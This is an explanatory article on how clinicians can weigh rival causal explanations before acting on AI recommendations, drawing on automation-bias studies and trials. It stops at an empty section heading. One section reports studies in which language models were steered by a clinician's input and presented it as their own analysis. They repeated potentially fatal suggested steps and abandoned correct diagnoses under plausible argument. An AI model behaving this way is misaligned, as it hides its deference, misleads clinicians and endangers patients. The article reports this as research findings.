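# Comparing rival causal explanations before acting on a clinical AI recommendation

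## What the practice is and who recommends it

Comparing rival causal explanations is one way for clinicians to evaluate an AI recommendation, such as an alert, a risk score, a diagnosis or a proposed treatment, before acting on it. The clinician names at least one other explanation for the same facts, asks which evidence would distinguish the two, looks for that evidence, and then decides. The practice has no standard protocol. Its steps come from advice that physicians, psychologists and educators have published separately, most of it in 2025 and 2026. Several of these authors call their own proposals untested.

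Suppose a 72-year-old woman becomes breathless on the third day after a hip replacement, and her blood oxygen falls. The hospital's software ranks pulmonary embolism (a clot that has travelled, usually from the leg veins, into the arteries of the lung) as the most likely cause and recommends a full dose of anticoagulant. Her doctor writes down a rival explanation, that she received a lot of intravenous fluid around the operation, her heart cannot cope with it, and fluid has backed up into her lungs. This would call for a different treatment, because a diuretic would relieve the overload, while an anticoagulant would do nothing for it and could make her fresh surgical wound bleed. So the doctor looks for a finding that one explanation predicts and the other does not.

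### The software, and two ways of relying on it badly

Such software is generally called clinical decision support. Réa-Neto and Vieira (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care*, sort it into three kinds. Rule-based systems encode explicit knowledge, for example to trigger an alert when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. Risk models learn from past records to estimate a probability, such as the chance that a patient is developing sepsis, but they don't explain why. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, write free text such as lists of diagnoses, summaries and plans. They can also hallucinate, which means they produce fluent, confident statements that are false.

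These differences change what the clinician has to do. Someone can usually read the rule behind an alert. A risk score doesn't include a cause, so the clinician has to come up with the explanation she will test. A language model gives a complete causal explanation, which can make it seem as though rival explanations have already been compared. *The NHS is fundamentally unprepared for AI*, from the UK's Royal College of Physicians, reports that 69% of 305 UK physicians already use personal access to tools such as ChatGPT for clinical questions.

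The practice is mainly a response to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured it with simple alerts. They gave 120 senior medical students nine simulated prescribing scenarios, each containing one genuine error. Students missed the error in 49.1% of scenarios with no alerts and 8.3% with correct alerts. In a third condition, the software failed to flag the real error and flagged a safe drug instead. Students then missed the error 77.8% of the time (an omission error). They also left out the safe drug 64.3% of the time (a commission error), compared with 7.4% with no alerts. The researchers had warned them that alerts were occasionally wrong, and they could consult a drug reference throughout.

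The effect seen in students in a simulation also appears in physicians with training in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 such physicians. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with error-free advice from a language model and 73.3% when some of the advice was flawed. Lyell and colleagues also point to earlier studies in which people followed wrong advice after looking at all the information they needed to refute it. A clinician can therefore open the chart without comparing its contents with the advice.

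Clinicians over-rely on AI when they follow wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject right advice. In the position paper *Explainable AI is dead, long live explainable AI!*, computer scientist Miller (2023) attributes both errors to fixation, which means searching for support for one hypothesis without considering others. Any method of reviewing AI advice therefore needs two scores: a rescue rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that it leads the clinician to replace with a right decision, and a loss rate, which is the share of right recommendations that it leads the clinician to abandon. Doubting every recommendation would tend to raise both rates.

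### What makes a hypothesis causal

A causal hypothesis states what process produced a finding, which lets a doctor predict further findings and responses to treatment. A list of possible diagnoses, such as pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and heart failure, does not yet do this. Corrao and Argano (2022), in *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning*, give the example of a breathless patient whose doctor suspects heart failure. If heart failure is the cause, the blood level of BNP, a hormone that the strained heart releases, should be high, and the great vein leading to the heart should look distended. If neither is true, the doctor has to reconsider and perhaps suspect pneumonia. Réa-Neto and Vieira add that a hypothesis must also explain the order in which things happened and how the patient responded to treatment.

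Here, a rival explanation is one that would account for the same facts as the AI's answer and would, if true, change what the clinician should do. Two explanations that lead to the same treatment tonight are not rivals for tonight's decision. Réa-Neto and Vieira similarly want the differential diagnosis (the set of conditions under consideration) to be a "hierarchy of hypotheses" rather than a "ritualistic list". They want it to include probabilities, mechanisms, the consequences of missing each condition, and tests that could change management.

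To separate rival explanations, a finding must be discriminating, meaning much more probable under one explanation than under another. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the finding's probability under one explanation by its probability under the other. Suppose, for illustration, that a chest X-ray shows fluid in 70% of patients like the woman above when the cause is overload and in 10% when it is a clot. Seeing fluid then has a likelihood ratio of 7 in favour of overload. D-dimer, a fragment that clots shed as they dissolve, would be much less useful because surgery raises it whether or not there is a clot. If it is high in 95% of such patients with a clot and 90% of those with overload, a high result has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 in favour of a clot and barely helps to distinguish the two, however well it fits the software's answer.

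Corrao and Argano note that causal reasoning of this sort confirms or refutes hypotheses but does not produce them. Medicine's standard account of where hypotheses come from dates from the 1970s, when Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka described diagnosis as hypothetico-deductive, meaning that clinicians form hypotheses early and then seek data to confirm, reject or reformulate them. An older, philosophical account comes from Charles Sanders Peirce, an American logician who died in 1914. He used the word abduction for the step from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would, if true, make the fact understandable. Omar and AlAhmad (2026) stress in *A Peircean framework for explainable and human-centred artificial intelligence* that this step yields a possibility which someone still has to test. Miller divides the process into five stages: a person observes something unexpected, generates candidate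 causes, judges their plausibility against evidence, provisionally adopts one, and reopens the question when new evidence appears.

Corrao and Argano use "abduction" for choosing the hypothesis that best explains the available evidence, while Omar and AlAhmad use it mainly for proposing one. The difference matters in practice because a doctor can choose well among the listed hypotheses even when the true cause is not one of them. The narrower sense, forming the hypothesis, fits the practice because naming a rival is a separate act from judging it. Peirce did not leave a procedure for forming hypotheses. Omar and AlAhmad report the criticism that abduction is not a fully specified logic of discovery, given how much perception goes into forming a hypothesis, and nothing in the later medical literature guarantees that a clinician who tries to name a rival will name the right one.

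The deliberate approach as a whole is also open to reasonable doubt. Research after the 1970s found that experts rely heavily on organized memory of earlier cases and much less on step-by-step rules. Miller cites a 2003 study by Coderre and colleagues in which intuition clearly outperformed hypothetico-deductive reasoning on gastroenterology diagnoses, and he warns against tools that try to override intuition. In his account, which follows the psychologist Gary Klein, experts use intuition to narrow the options to a few likely ones and then examine these one by one. A written comparison could fit into that examination, but it is a poor substitute for the intuitive narrowing.

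### Explaining the patient and explaining the output

Miller separates two kinds of reasoning that occur at the same time whenever a clinician uses decision support. The clinician is trying to explain a symptom, with diseases or mechanisms as the hypotheses, and also to explain the tool's output, with hypotheses about which inputs and computations produced it.

In the hip case, a patient-side explanation is that a clot in the woman's lung arteries is making her breathless. An output-side explanation is that the software ranked embolism first because it had her operation on file but never received her fluid chart. Both could be true. Finding a flaw in how the software reached its answer makes that answer weaker evidence, but a clot remains as probable as the other evidence makes it. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and treat a confirmed diagnosis as proof that the software reached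 it soundly. Réa-Neto and Vieira remind trainees that a model may be right for the wrong reason.

Most explanation features in AI products show which inputs drove the output. Developers want to know this, but it is only part of what a doctor needs. Miller proposes a design he calls Evaluative AI, which would give evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation. A rationale printed beside the software's answer does not by itself establish what drove the output or give a doctor everything they need. Omar and AlAhmad recommend that users treat the factors in such a rationale as candidate hypotheses rather than established causes.

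### Who gives the advice

Psychologists Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026) give the plainest version of the practice in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, which is about AI users in general. They advise users to form their own view of a case, and to think of "at least one plausible alternative", before looking at the AI's answer or the reasons given for it. Users should then ask what evidence would distinguish the AI's hypothesis from its strongest competitor, and what observation would show that the AI is wrong. Their theory is that seeing an answer early can keep alternatives from coming to mind at all. The article reports no new experiment.

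Clinicians give the same advice for different reasons. Nguyen (2026), in *Don’t let AI steal your first thought*, a post on the *Journal of Medical Ethics* blog, worries that trainees will never learn to build a differential diagnosis if software always builds it first. He uses the example of chest pain, where only 5.1% of about 42.6 million US emergency visits ended in a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a threatened one), so the doctor's first task is to hold several possibilities in mind. He wants reasoning to begin with human judgment, which AI can then "challenge, expand, or stress-test". His argument concerns skill over a career, so it could hold even if the habit didn't help the current patient. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, focuses more on the decision itself. In what he calls calibrated reliance, the clinician forms hypotheses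 first, treats the AI output as one item of evidence and verifies any disagreement. He presents this as one end of a conceptual scale, not as an observed type of clinician.

Other papers recommend only parts of the practice. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review of sepsis care, recommends "independent first-pass assessment, structured contradiction checks" and a diagnostic time-out when the AI conflicts with the patient's physiology. *Generative AI in psychiatric education* (2026) proposes that learners use the history and mental state examination to justify keeping or striking each item on an AI-generated differential. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) covers models that go along with whatever the user already believes. Its suggested safeguards, which it labels hypothesis-generating,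 include documenting the clinician's and the model's judgments separately and asking the model to challenge assumptions in the prompt.

Teaching hospitals have something closer to a procedure. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin proposed DEFT-AI (diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching) in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2025. According to *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, a summary of their article, the supervisor asks how the trainee reasoned and used the AI, then examines the supporting and opposing evidence. The American allergists' academy (AAAAI) presents the scheme to its supervisors in a 2026 handout, *Teaching Fellows About AI*. Accounts differ on timing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes DEFT-AI as requiring trainees to state their own reasoning before they see the AI's recommendations, whereas the summary and the handout describe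 a conversation that can take place after the trainee has consulted the tool.

US law has a related but weaker provision. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, lists four conditions for decision support software to avoid regulation as a medical device. One is that the software should enable professionals to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation. This condition concerns the product's intended use and does not require doctors to name a rival explanation.

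Some of this agreement rests on one 2021 laboratory experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which Miller, Pham and colleagues, and Réa-Neto and Vieira all cite as evidence that making people think first reduces over-reliance. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) openly dissent. In *Clinician in the loop*, published in *The BMJ*, they argue that oversight by clinicians cannot serve as a failsafe and moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They describe an endocrinologist who sees a benign thyroid cyst on ultrasound while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. To override the tool, she has to document her decision, provide reassurance and justify not taking a biopsy. Comparing explanations adds to that work, and those who recommend it say little about who should find the time.

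### Nine principles for the bedside

Réa-Neto and Vieira, writing for intensive care, give the fullest set of instructions. Condensed, their nine principles run as follows.

1. In high-risk decisions, form an independent picture of the problem before consulting the AI, and keep the AI for uncertain, complex or unexpectedly deteriorating cases.
2. Ask for a differential diagnosis instead of a single answer, and treat the output as a source of hypotheses.
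3. Do not count agreement between clinician and model as independent confirmation.
4. Require the model to state its uncertainty, assumptions and missing data, while remembering that a language model's stated confidence is not reliably calibrated.
5. Test the output against pathophysiology, and reject it if it is mechanistically implausible, ignores a critical missing datum or conflicts with bedside findings.
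6. Check treatment recommendations against reliable sources before acting on them.
7. Let the clinician resolve disagreements, document them and, when the stakes are high, revisit them with the team, in keeping with the patient's values and goals.
8. Make clear in the record that the final decision was human and accountable.
9. Enter no identifiable patient data into tools that the institution has not approved.

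The last two are about accountability and privacy and would apply to any use of the software. The first five and the seventh describe the comparison itself. The third deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the doctor and the model generally work from the same notes. A missing fluid chart therefore misleads both, and they may agree only because they lack the same information.

Under the fifth, implausibility is grounds for rejecting an answer, but plausibility is not grounds for accepting one. Réa-Neto and Vieira write that a plausible mechanism can support a hypothesis but does not by itself confirm it. In the hip case, a clot and an overloaded heart both cause breathlessness by mechanisms that any doctor knows, so plausibility does not help the doctor choose between them. Rejecting answers as implausible is also risky, because a doctor who misunderstands the physiology may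 confidently reject a correct answer from the AI.

In their worked example, a 74-year-old woman with a weakened immune system, ten days into mechanical ventilation for COVID-19 pneumonia, develops low oxygen that does not respond to treatment. The team considers ventilator-associated pneumonia, an embolism and fluid overload. A raised D-dimer and a newly dilated right side of the heart favour embolism. The team then uses a language model as a "cognitive adversary", and it adds two rarer causes, air and tumour fragments in the lung's vessels. The team checks what would have to be true for each. Nobody had recently handled a central venous catheter or opened the ventilator circuit, and she had no known cancer, so the team rejects both. They give the anticoagulant as originally planned and record that the model's agreement was not independent confirmation. The example ends without establishing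 whether she had a clot.

Réa-Neto and Vieira acknowledge that little evidence supports their principles, which they offer as a framework for evaluation, not as a validated protocol. They write that no controlled trial has shown that pausing to reconsider a diagnosis improves diagnostic outcomes, and that nobody has formally evaluated the diagnostic value of checking a hypothesis against pathophysiology. They ask for prospective studies in intensive care that would measure diagnostic accuracy, time to appropriate treatment and the number of preventable diagnostic errors.

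## Recording an independent assessment before reading the AI's answer

To compare the AI's explanation with her own, a clinician has to form hers before reading the AI's. Nobody has tested exactly what she should write down. Pham and colleagues ask for a judgment and at least one alternative, and Réa-Neto and Vieira want a mechanism that accounts for the findings. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which physicians had to list three diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then give a final diagnosis and three next steps.

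Together these suggest a short note with five entries. For the woman with the new hip, it might read as follows (the figures are illustrative).

- Problem: breathless since this morning, third day after a hip replacement, oxygen saturation 88%, three litres more fluid in than out since the operation.
- Leading hypothesis: fluid overload.
- Alternative: pulmonary embolism.
- Mechanism: her heart cannot pump the extra fluid onward and it has backed up into the lungs, or a clot from a leg vein has blocked an artery in the lung.
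- Provisional plan: oxygen now, stop the drip, chest X-ray. Give a diuretic if the X-ray shows fluid, and scan the lung arteries if it does not.

The plan is easy to leave out, but it shows whether the two hypotheses are rivals. It also lets the doctor check later whether the AI changed her decision. Without it, she has to remember what she would have done, and the AI's answer may have influenced that memory.

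### How an early answer could crowd out alternatives

Pham and colleagues base their theory of why the order matters on how memory works. The findings in front of a doctor act as cues that bring to mind a few candidate diagnoses, not every one she knows, and under time pressure or mental load she can keep only a few of them active. The ones that come to mind early influence what she looks for next. On this theory, an AI answer is another cue. If she sees it before she has thought of anything else, the diagnosis it names becomes active first, and others may never become active enough for her to consider. She can then read the chart carefully and write a coherent rationale without comparing the AI's diagnosis with any other. A doctor who reads "pulmonary embolism" first may look for a swollen calf and a fast pulse and never ask how much fluid the woman received.

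The theory also applies to the explanation printed beside the AI's answer. If the explanation only supports the answer, it should make alternatives harder to think of, because it adds cues that point to the same answer. An explanation that includes an alternative and the evidence that would distinguish the two should bring more possibilities to mind. A confidence percentage alone might make the doctor more cautious, but it doesn't help her decide what else to consider.

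Other accounts explain over-reliance differently. A clinician may defer to the software because she trusts it more than herself, anchor on its answer by starting from it and adjusting too little, or accept it because checking takes effort. In each case she could have thought of the right alternative and still weighed it badly, whereas Pham and colleagues think she may never have thought of it. A warning that the software is often wrong might correct excessive trust, but it would not tell her which diagnosis she had missed.

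Their theory predicts that two clinicians who report equal trust in an AI will still rely on it differently if different alternatives have come to mind, which could distinguish it from the other theories. More generally, it predicts that the timing and content of an explanation will change how many alternatives people generate and what information they look for, even after researchers control for trust, perceived authority and effort. A proper test would have to record people's hypotheses and searches for evidence as well as their final answers, which none of the experiments below did.

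### Experiments on judging first

Psychologists and designers use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step that interrupts a snap decision. The idea is older than AI advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces it to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, diagnostic time-outs and a rule that the doctor must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

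*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied this approach to AI advice. In the online study, 199 laypeople looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI recognized the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some rounds participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In others they had to answer first and could revise after seeing the suggestion, had to wait 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

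When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. The three forcing designs raised this to 27%, but people with no AI reached 49%, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Averaged over good and bad advice, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. The forcing designs were also unpopular, and participants found them more complex. Higher ratings for trust and preference were associated with worse performance when the AI was wrong. On average, forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

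The experiment offers only weak support for writing first in particular. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the results give no reason to prefer answering first to a 30-second wait. The experiment also doesn't test the memory theory well, because participants chose from a list of about ten ingredients instead of having to think of their own. Participants followed wrong suggestions about the ingredient 48% of the time with forcing and 64% without it, while their reported trust did not change significantly. Both the memory theory and an account based on saved effort would predict this result.

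Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested the order more directly, with trainee teachers in China. Yan randomly assigned 240 of them to judge classroom scenarios before seeing AI advice, after seeing it, or without it. The two AI groups each worked through 12 scenarios, half with good advice and half with plausible but misleading advice. An answer counted as correct only if both the teaching plan and the reason for it matched an expert panel's choice. With misleading advice, trainees who judged first were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. With good advice, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%, a difference well within chance.

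The judge-first group recorded an answer before seeing the advice, so Yan could also count how often the advice changed it. Misleading advice turned a right answer into a wrong one in 10.3% of responses, and good advice turned a wrong answer into a right one in 19.5%. Yan could not count these changes in the group that saw the advice first. Being able to track them is a practical reason to record an assessment first, whatever the effect on accuracy.

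Forcing interventions do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three of them failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgments of violence risk. The interventions were least effective among participants who did not much enjoy effortful thinking.

Professionals working in their own field show a smaller effect than Yan's students. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked which of 33 findings each one showed. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image, and eight saw it only after recording a provisional answer. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its output from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. Almost all of the gap came from non-urgent findings. For critical findings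 the figures were 67% and 65%, perhaps because the radiologists already took more care over them.

Answering first had drawbacks in this study. Radiologists who did so changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output, or about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI had disagreed, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. They also rated the AI as less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, a study of a diagnostic model called AMIE, also found that clinicians tended to anchor on the list of diagnoses they had made unaided. Pride may be part of the reason. *The Devil's Advocate* argues that contradictions are more obvious when AI advice arrives after a doctor has committed to an answer, and that senior experts may feel them as a threat to their standing.

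But people who record an answer first do not always keep it. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians recorded a diagnosis from an image of the ear and then saw the AI's. They disagreed with it in 499 of 1,300 assessments and switched to its answer in 79% of those. Across all the assessments, they corrected 384 initial errors after seeing the AI's answer and abandoned 46 correct answers. Professors switched less often than residents. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it doesn't show which order is better. It is unclear why the radiologists kept their answers and these clinicians did not, and the tasks differed in too many ways to support a good guess.

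### The Everett trial

Everett and colleagues compared the two orders on open-ended diagnosis, where physicians must think of the possibilities themselves. They recruited 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine: 39 residents and 31 attendings (doctors who have finished their training). Each had one hour to complete as many as they could of six written cases based on real patients. The analysis covered 254 completed cases. The AI was a customized version of GPT-4 that offered five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps.

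In the AI-first arm, 27 physicians pasted the case into the AI, then wrote their answers with its help. In the AI-second arm, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. The AI was supposed to analyse the case independently, then set out where it agreed and disagreed with the physician. The physician could then keep or revise the original answers. Graders marked everything on a 19-point scale without knowing which arm it came from.

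| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, as the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 points in favour of AI first. The AI-first arm scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that would affect a patient most directly, and chance is a less likely explanation for that difference (p = 0.026). The two arms hardly differed in how well they set out the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

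The 75% baseline comes from the answers that the AI-second physicians wrote before they consulted the AI. The gain for that arm therefore compares the same physicians before and after they used the AI, and they had also had a second look at the case. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The result weakens the case for writing first, and it has several possible explanations. The AI alone outscored the unaided physicians by 12 points, so physicians who relied on it would usually do better. The trial did not deliberately include wrong advice, and judging first helped with wrong advice in the experiments by Buçinca and by Yan. Both arms also had to weigh three diagnoses against the evidence, so even the AI-first physicians compared explanations in a structured way. And the AI had offered them five possibilities, which on Pham and colleagues' theory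 should narrow a doctor's thinking less than a single answer would.

The AI-second arm differed in more than timing, because its physicians gave the AI their own answers before it produced its analysis. The trial therefore did not test writing an answer first and keeping it from the AI, and the transcripts suggest that whether the AI sees the answer matters a good deal.

### When the clinician's view steers the model

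The AI in the trial was instructed to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's input. Everett and colleagues noticed signs in the transcripts that it had not done so, and they checked a sample of 58 cases, half from each arm. The AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen the physician's answers, compared with 3% when it had not. For next steps, complete overlap was 52%, compared with 24%. In many cases, physicians in the AI-second arm therefore received a second opinion that repeated much of their own.

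In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used 21 configurations of models and reasoning settings, and ran each case 20 times per condition. The model saw either the case alone or the case with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to work independently. When the prompt included an expert's list, the share of runs in which the model gave at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For next steps, it rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

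With an expert's list of diagnoses, the models included the correct diagnosis more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average, but the list contained that diagnosis and a model could have copied it. The researchers then removed the correct diagnosis from the list and replaced the expert's next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest. The models then included the correct diagnosis less often than when they worked alone, by 5.4 points on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and zero for Gemini 3 Pro at its higher reasoning setting. GPT-4o also repeated 77.8% of the suggested steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

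These models date from 2024 and 2025, so a hospital would need to repeat the test on the model it uses now. The figures still help interpret the Everett trial, which used a GPT-4 model, because GPT-4o was among the most easily steered of the models tested. Writing an assessment first might look better in a trial with a model that is harder to steer.

Lopez and colleagues call the effect content steering and distinguish it from sycophancy, in which the model visibly agrees with the user. A steered model presents the clinician's suggestions as the product of its own analysis, so the clinician has no easy way to notice the influence. If the doctor in the hip case types that she suspects fluid overload and the AI then ranks overload first, she has learned very little. A later section explains why agreement is weak confirmation even when nobody has steered the model.

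Arguing with the model afterwards carries a similar risk. When Lopez and colleagues argued plausibly for a wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer 97% of the time. The versions of GPT-5 set to reason before answering did so only 6% to 7% of the time, but they also accepted a valid correction in only about 27% of cases. Whether a model changes its answer under pressure is therefore weak evidence of whether the doctor is right.

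### When to write first, and how to keep the two views apart

Judging first tends to help when the AI is wrong and may cost something when it is right, so its value depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let *w* be the share of wrong advice, *G* the accuracy gained by writing first when the advice is wrong, and *L* the accuracy lost when it is right. Writing first raises average accuracy when

*w* × *G* > (1 − *w*) × *L*, which is the same as *w* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

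Yan's trainee teachers gained 16.2 points from writing first when the advice was wrong and lost 1.0 when it was right, so for them writing first would help on average once more than about 6% of the advice was wrong. That threshold is very uncertain, because the data are also compatible with a loss of roughly 12 points when the advice was right, which would raise it to about 43%. For the findings on which Fogliato and colleagues expected radiologists to disagree least, answering first gained 4 points when the AI was wrong and lost 2 when it was right, which puts the threshold at one in three. Their AI was wrong less often than that, about 6% of the time overall, and, as expected, the radiologists who saw its output from the start were slightly more accurate, at 91% against 90%.

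So a blanket rule to write first is hard to defend on accuracy alone. A clinician rarely knows *w* for the tool she is using, and the calculation treats every error as equally bad, which no doctor would do. The case for writing first is strongest when the AI recommends something dangerous or hard to reverse, when she has reason to think the software lacks information that she has, or when the patient is unlike those it was tested on. A recommendation for a full dose of anticoagulant three days after surgery, from software that was not given the fluid chart, meets the first two conditions.

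Recording an assessment first adds little time per patient, but the time adds up over a day. Fogliato and colleagues found no difference, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image. In the Everett trial, the AI-second arm took 57 seconds longer per case, which could have been due to chance. After the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the gap was 92 seconds, which would come to about half an hour over twenty consultations. In an emergency, treatment comes first. The woman with the new hip needs oxygen whichever explanation is right, and her doctor can write the note once it is running. A doctor also can't write first when an alert she didn't request interrupts her, as a drug-interaction warning does.

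The considerations differ for students, because they are there to acquire a skill. In *When AI Becomes the First Consultant*, Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez (2026) propose a two-round exercise. The student analyses a case, lists possible diagnoses and justifies a choice, then consults the AI and makes any changes. A comparison with a marking scheme then shows whether the diagnoses were appropriate and where the errors were. They also suggest oral examinations without AI. They describe the supposed benefits for reasoning as conceptual, and no trial has shown that the exercise produces better doctors. Nguyen's worry about lost practice is still reason enough to use the exercise in training, even where the AI would score higher than the student.

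In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, participants typically formed their own view and then used a language model to check it. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Patients may also prefer this order. In one experiment in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants volunteered that they would like the physician to form an assessment before receiving AI support.

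A clinician who writes her assessment first should keep it out of the prompt. For the models that conform most readily, Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" workflow, in which the AI lists its own diagnoses before the clinician enters her reasoning. She can follow this workflow and still write first if she records her view somewhere the software cannot read it, enters the findings without her interpretation, and saves the AI's answer. If she wants a critique of her plan, she can then share her note, but she should count the model's later output as commentary on her view rather than a second opinion.

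It is hard to keep the clinician's assessment from influencing the AI's answer. Software that draws on the patient's record may read a note that she has already saved there. Her choice of findings can also reveal her diagnosis, since a summary that dwells on fluid balance and omits the state of the legs already points to overload. Entering the full set of observations is safer than entering a summary written with a diagnosis in mind.

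If the clinician has already told the model what she thinks, she can start a new conversation with the findings alone. If she has to include her reasoning, admitting doubt helps. Lopez and colleagues tested three models with a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" placed before the clinician's input. The models recovered the correct diagnoses they had lost because of flawed input, kept the benefit of expert input, and repeated fewer of the mildly and moderately harmful suggestions. The statement was less reliable against the most dangerous suggestions, which GPT-5 in particular kept repeating.

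## Writing down rival causes of the patient's findings

The woman with the new hip was short of oxygen, but her circulation was holding up. Suppose a 68-year-old man on the same ward also becomes breathless three days after a hip replacement, but is sicker. His pulse is 118, his blood pressure 94/60, his oxygen saturation 89% and his temperature 37.9 °C. His blood lactate, which often rises when tissues get too little blood, is 3.1 mmol/L (normal is below about 2). The patient and his figures are invented for illustration. The hospital's software reports probable sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It recommends antibiotics and a large fluid bolus, perhaps two litres run quickly into a vein.

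If he has sepsis, the bolus makes sense, because infection widens the blood vessels and makes them leak, and fluid helps to refill them. But a large clot in the lungs or a failing heart could produce the same figures, and in either case the bolus may do harm. A clot forces the right side of the heart to pump against a blockage, and extra fluid can stretch that side until it squeezes the left side and the blood pressure drops further. If the left side is failing, the extra fluid backs up into the lungs. A better blood pressure after the bolus would not show that it was safe, because, as Réa-Neto and Vieira point out, a patient can respond to fluid and still be harmed by it.

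### Where to look for rivals

The direction in which people reason seems to affect whether they consider rival causes. *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* reports three studies, one with medical professionals, in which people neglected alternative causes when they reasoned from a cause to its effect, but not when they reasoned from an effect to its cause. An AI answer can lead a doctor to reason from cause to effect. The doctor reads "sepsis", asks whether sepsis would give the patient a fast pulse and low blood pressure, and finds that it would. She would do better to start from the findings and ask what could make his blood pressure and oxygen fall together.

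She can then work from mechanism, asking what has gone wrong in the body before asking which disease caused it. Réa-Neto and Vieira distinguish four mechanisms of shock, the state in which too little blood reaches the organs. The vessels may be too wide, which in this man would suggest sepsis. They may hold too little blood, which would suggest bleeding, perhaps into the thigh around the new joint. The heart may pump too weakly, which would suggest cardiac failure, possibly after a heart attack. Or something may block the flow, which would suggest pulmonary embolism. She can then ask which of the three rivals to sepsis also explain the low oxygen. Bleeding does not, at least on its own. The lactate does not help her choose between them, since Réa-Neto and Vieira list eight possible causes for the same value, including poor blood flow, laboured breathing and liver trouble as well as sepsis.

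Some rival causes belong on the list because they are dangerous, even if they are unlikely. A large embolism can kill within hours, and hip surgery makes clots more likely. Sepsis is also dangerous to miss, so finding a good rival is not enough reason to drop the software's answer.

The drug chart is also worth checking, because his treatment could be the cause. Since the operation he has probably had intravenous fluid, which can overload a weak heart, opioids, which can slow his breathing, and a small preventive dose of anticoagulant, which makes bleeding more likely. Réa-Neto and Vieira also suggest asking which treatment might be masking the picture. Regular paracetamol can hold a fever down, so a temperature of 37.9 °C is poor evidence against infection, and this favours the software's explanation over its rivals.

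She should also ask what the software's answer leaves unexplained, starting with where the infection is. Pneumonia would explain his low oxygen directly, but an infected wound or bladder would not, unless his lungs had also begun to fail. Until someone finds an infection in his chest, "sepsis" doesn't fully explain his breathlessness. Asking about the breathlessness replaces a vague label with a causal hypothesis, pneumonia, which predicts a cough, crackles through the stethoscope and a patch on the X-ray.

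Finally, he may have two things wrong with him. Réa-Neto and Vieira warn of "search satisficing", in which finding one abnormality makes a doctor less inclined to look for others. Pneumonia can push a weak heart into failure, and sepsis can itself weaken the heart muscle. "Pneumonia with cardiac failure" is worth a separate line in the note because it calls for a different plan, antibiotics without the large bolus. Listing it also makes clear that the software recommended two treatments, and that the main rival explanations are stronger reasons against the fluid than against the antibiotics. Four single causes make six possible pairs, so it is sensible to write down only those in which one cause could have brought on the other.

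Réa-Neto and Vieira consider such questions sound and widely taught, but say that nobody has yet shown how much they reduce diagnostic error.

### Which rivals are worth testing

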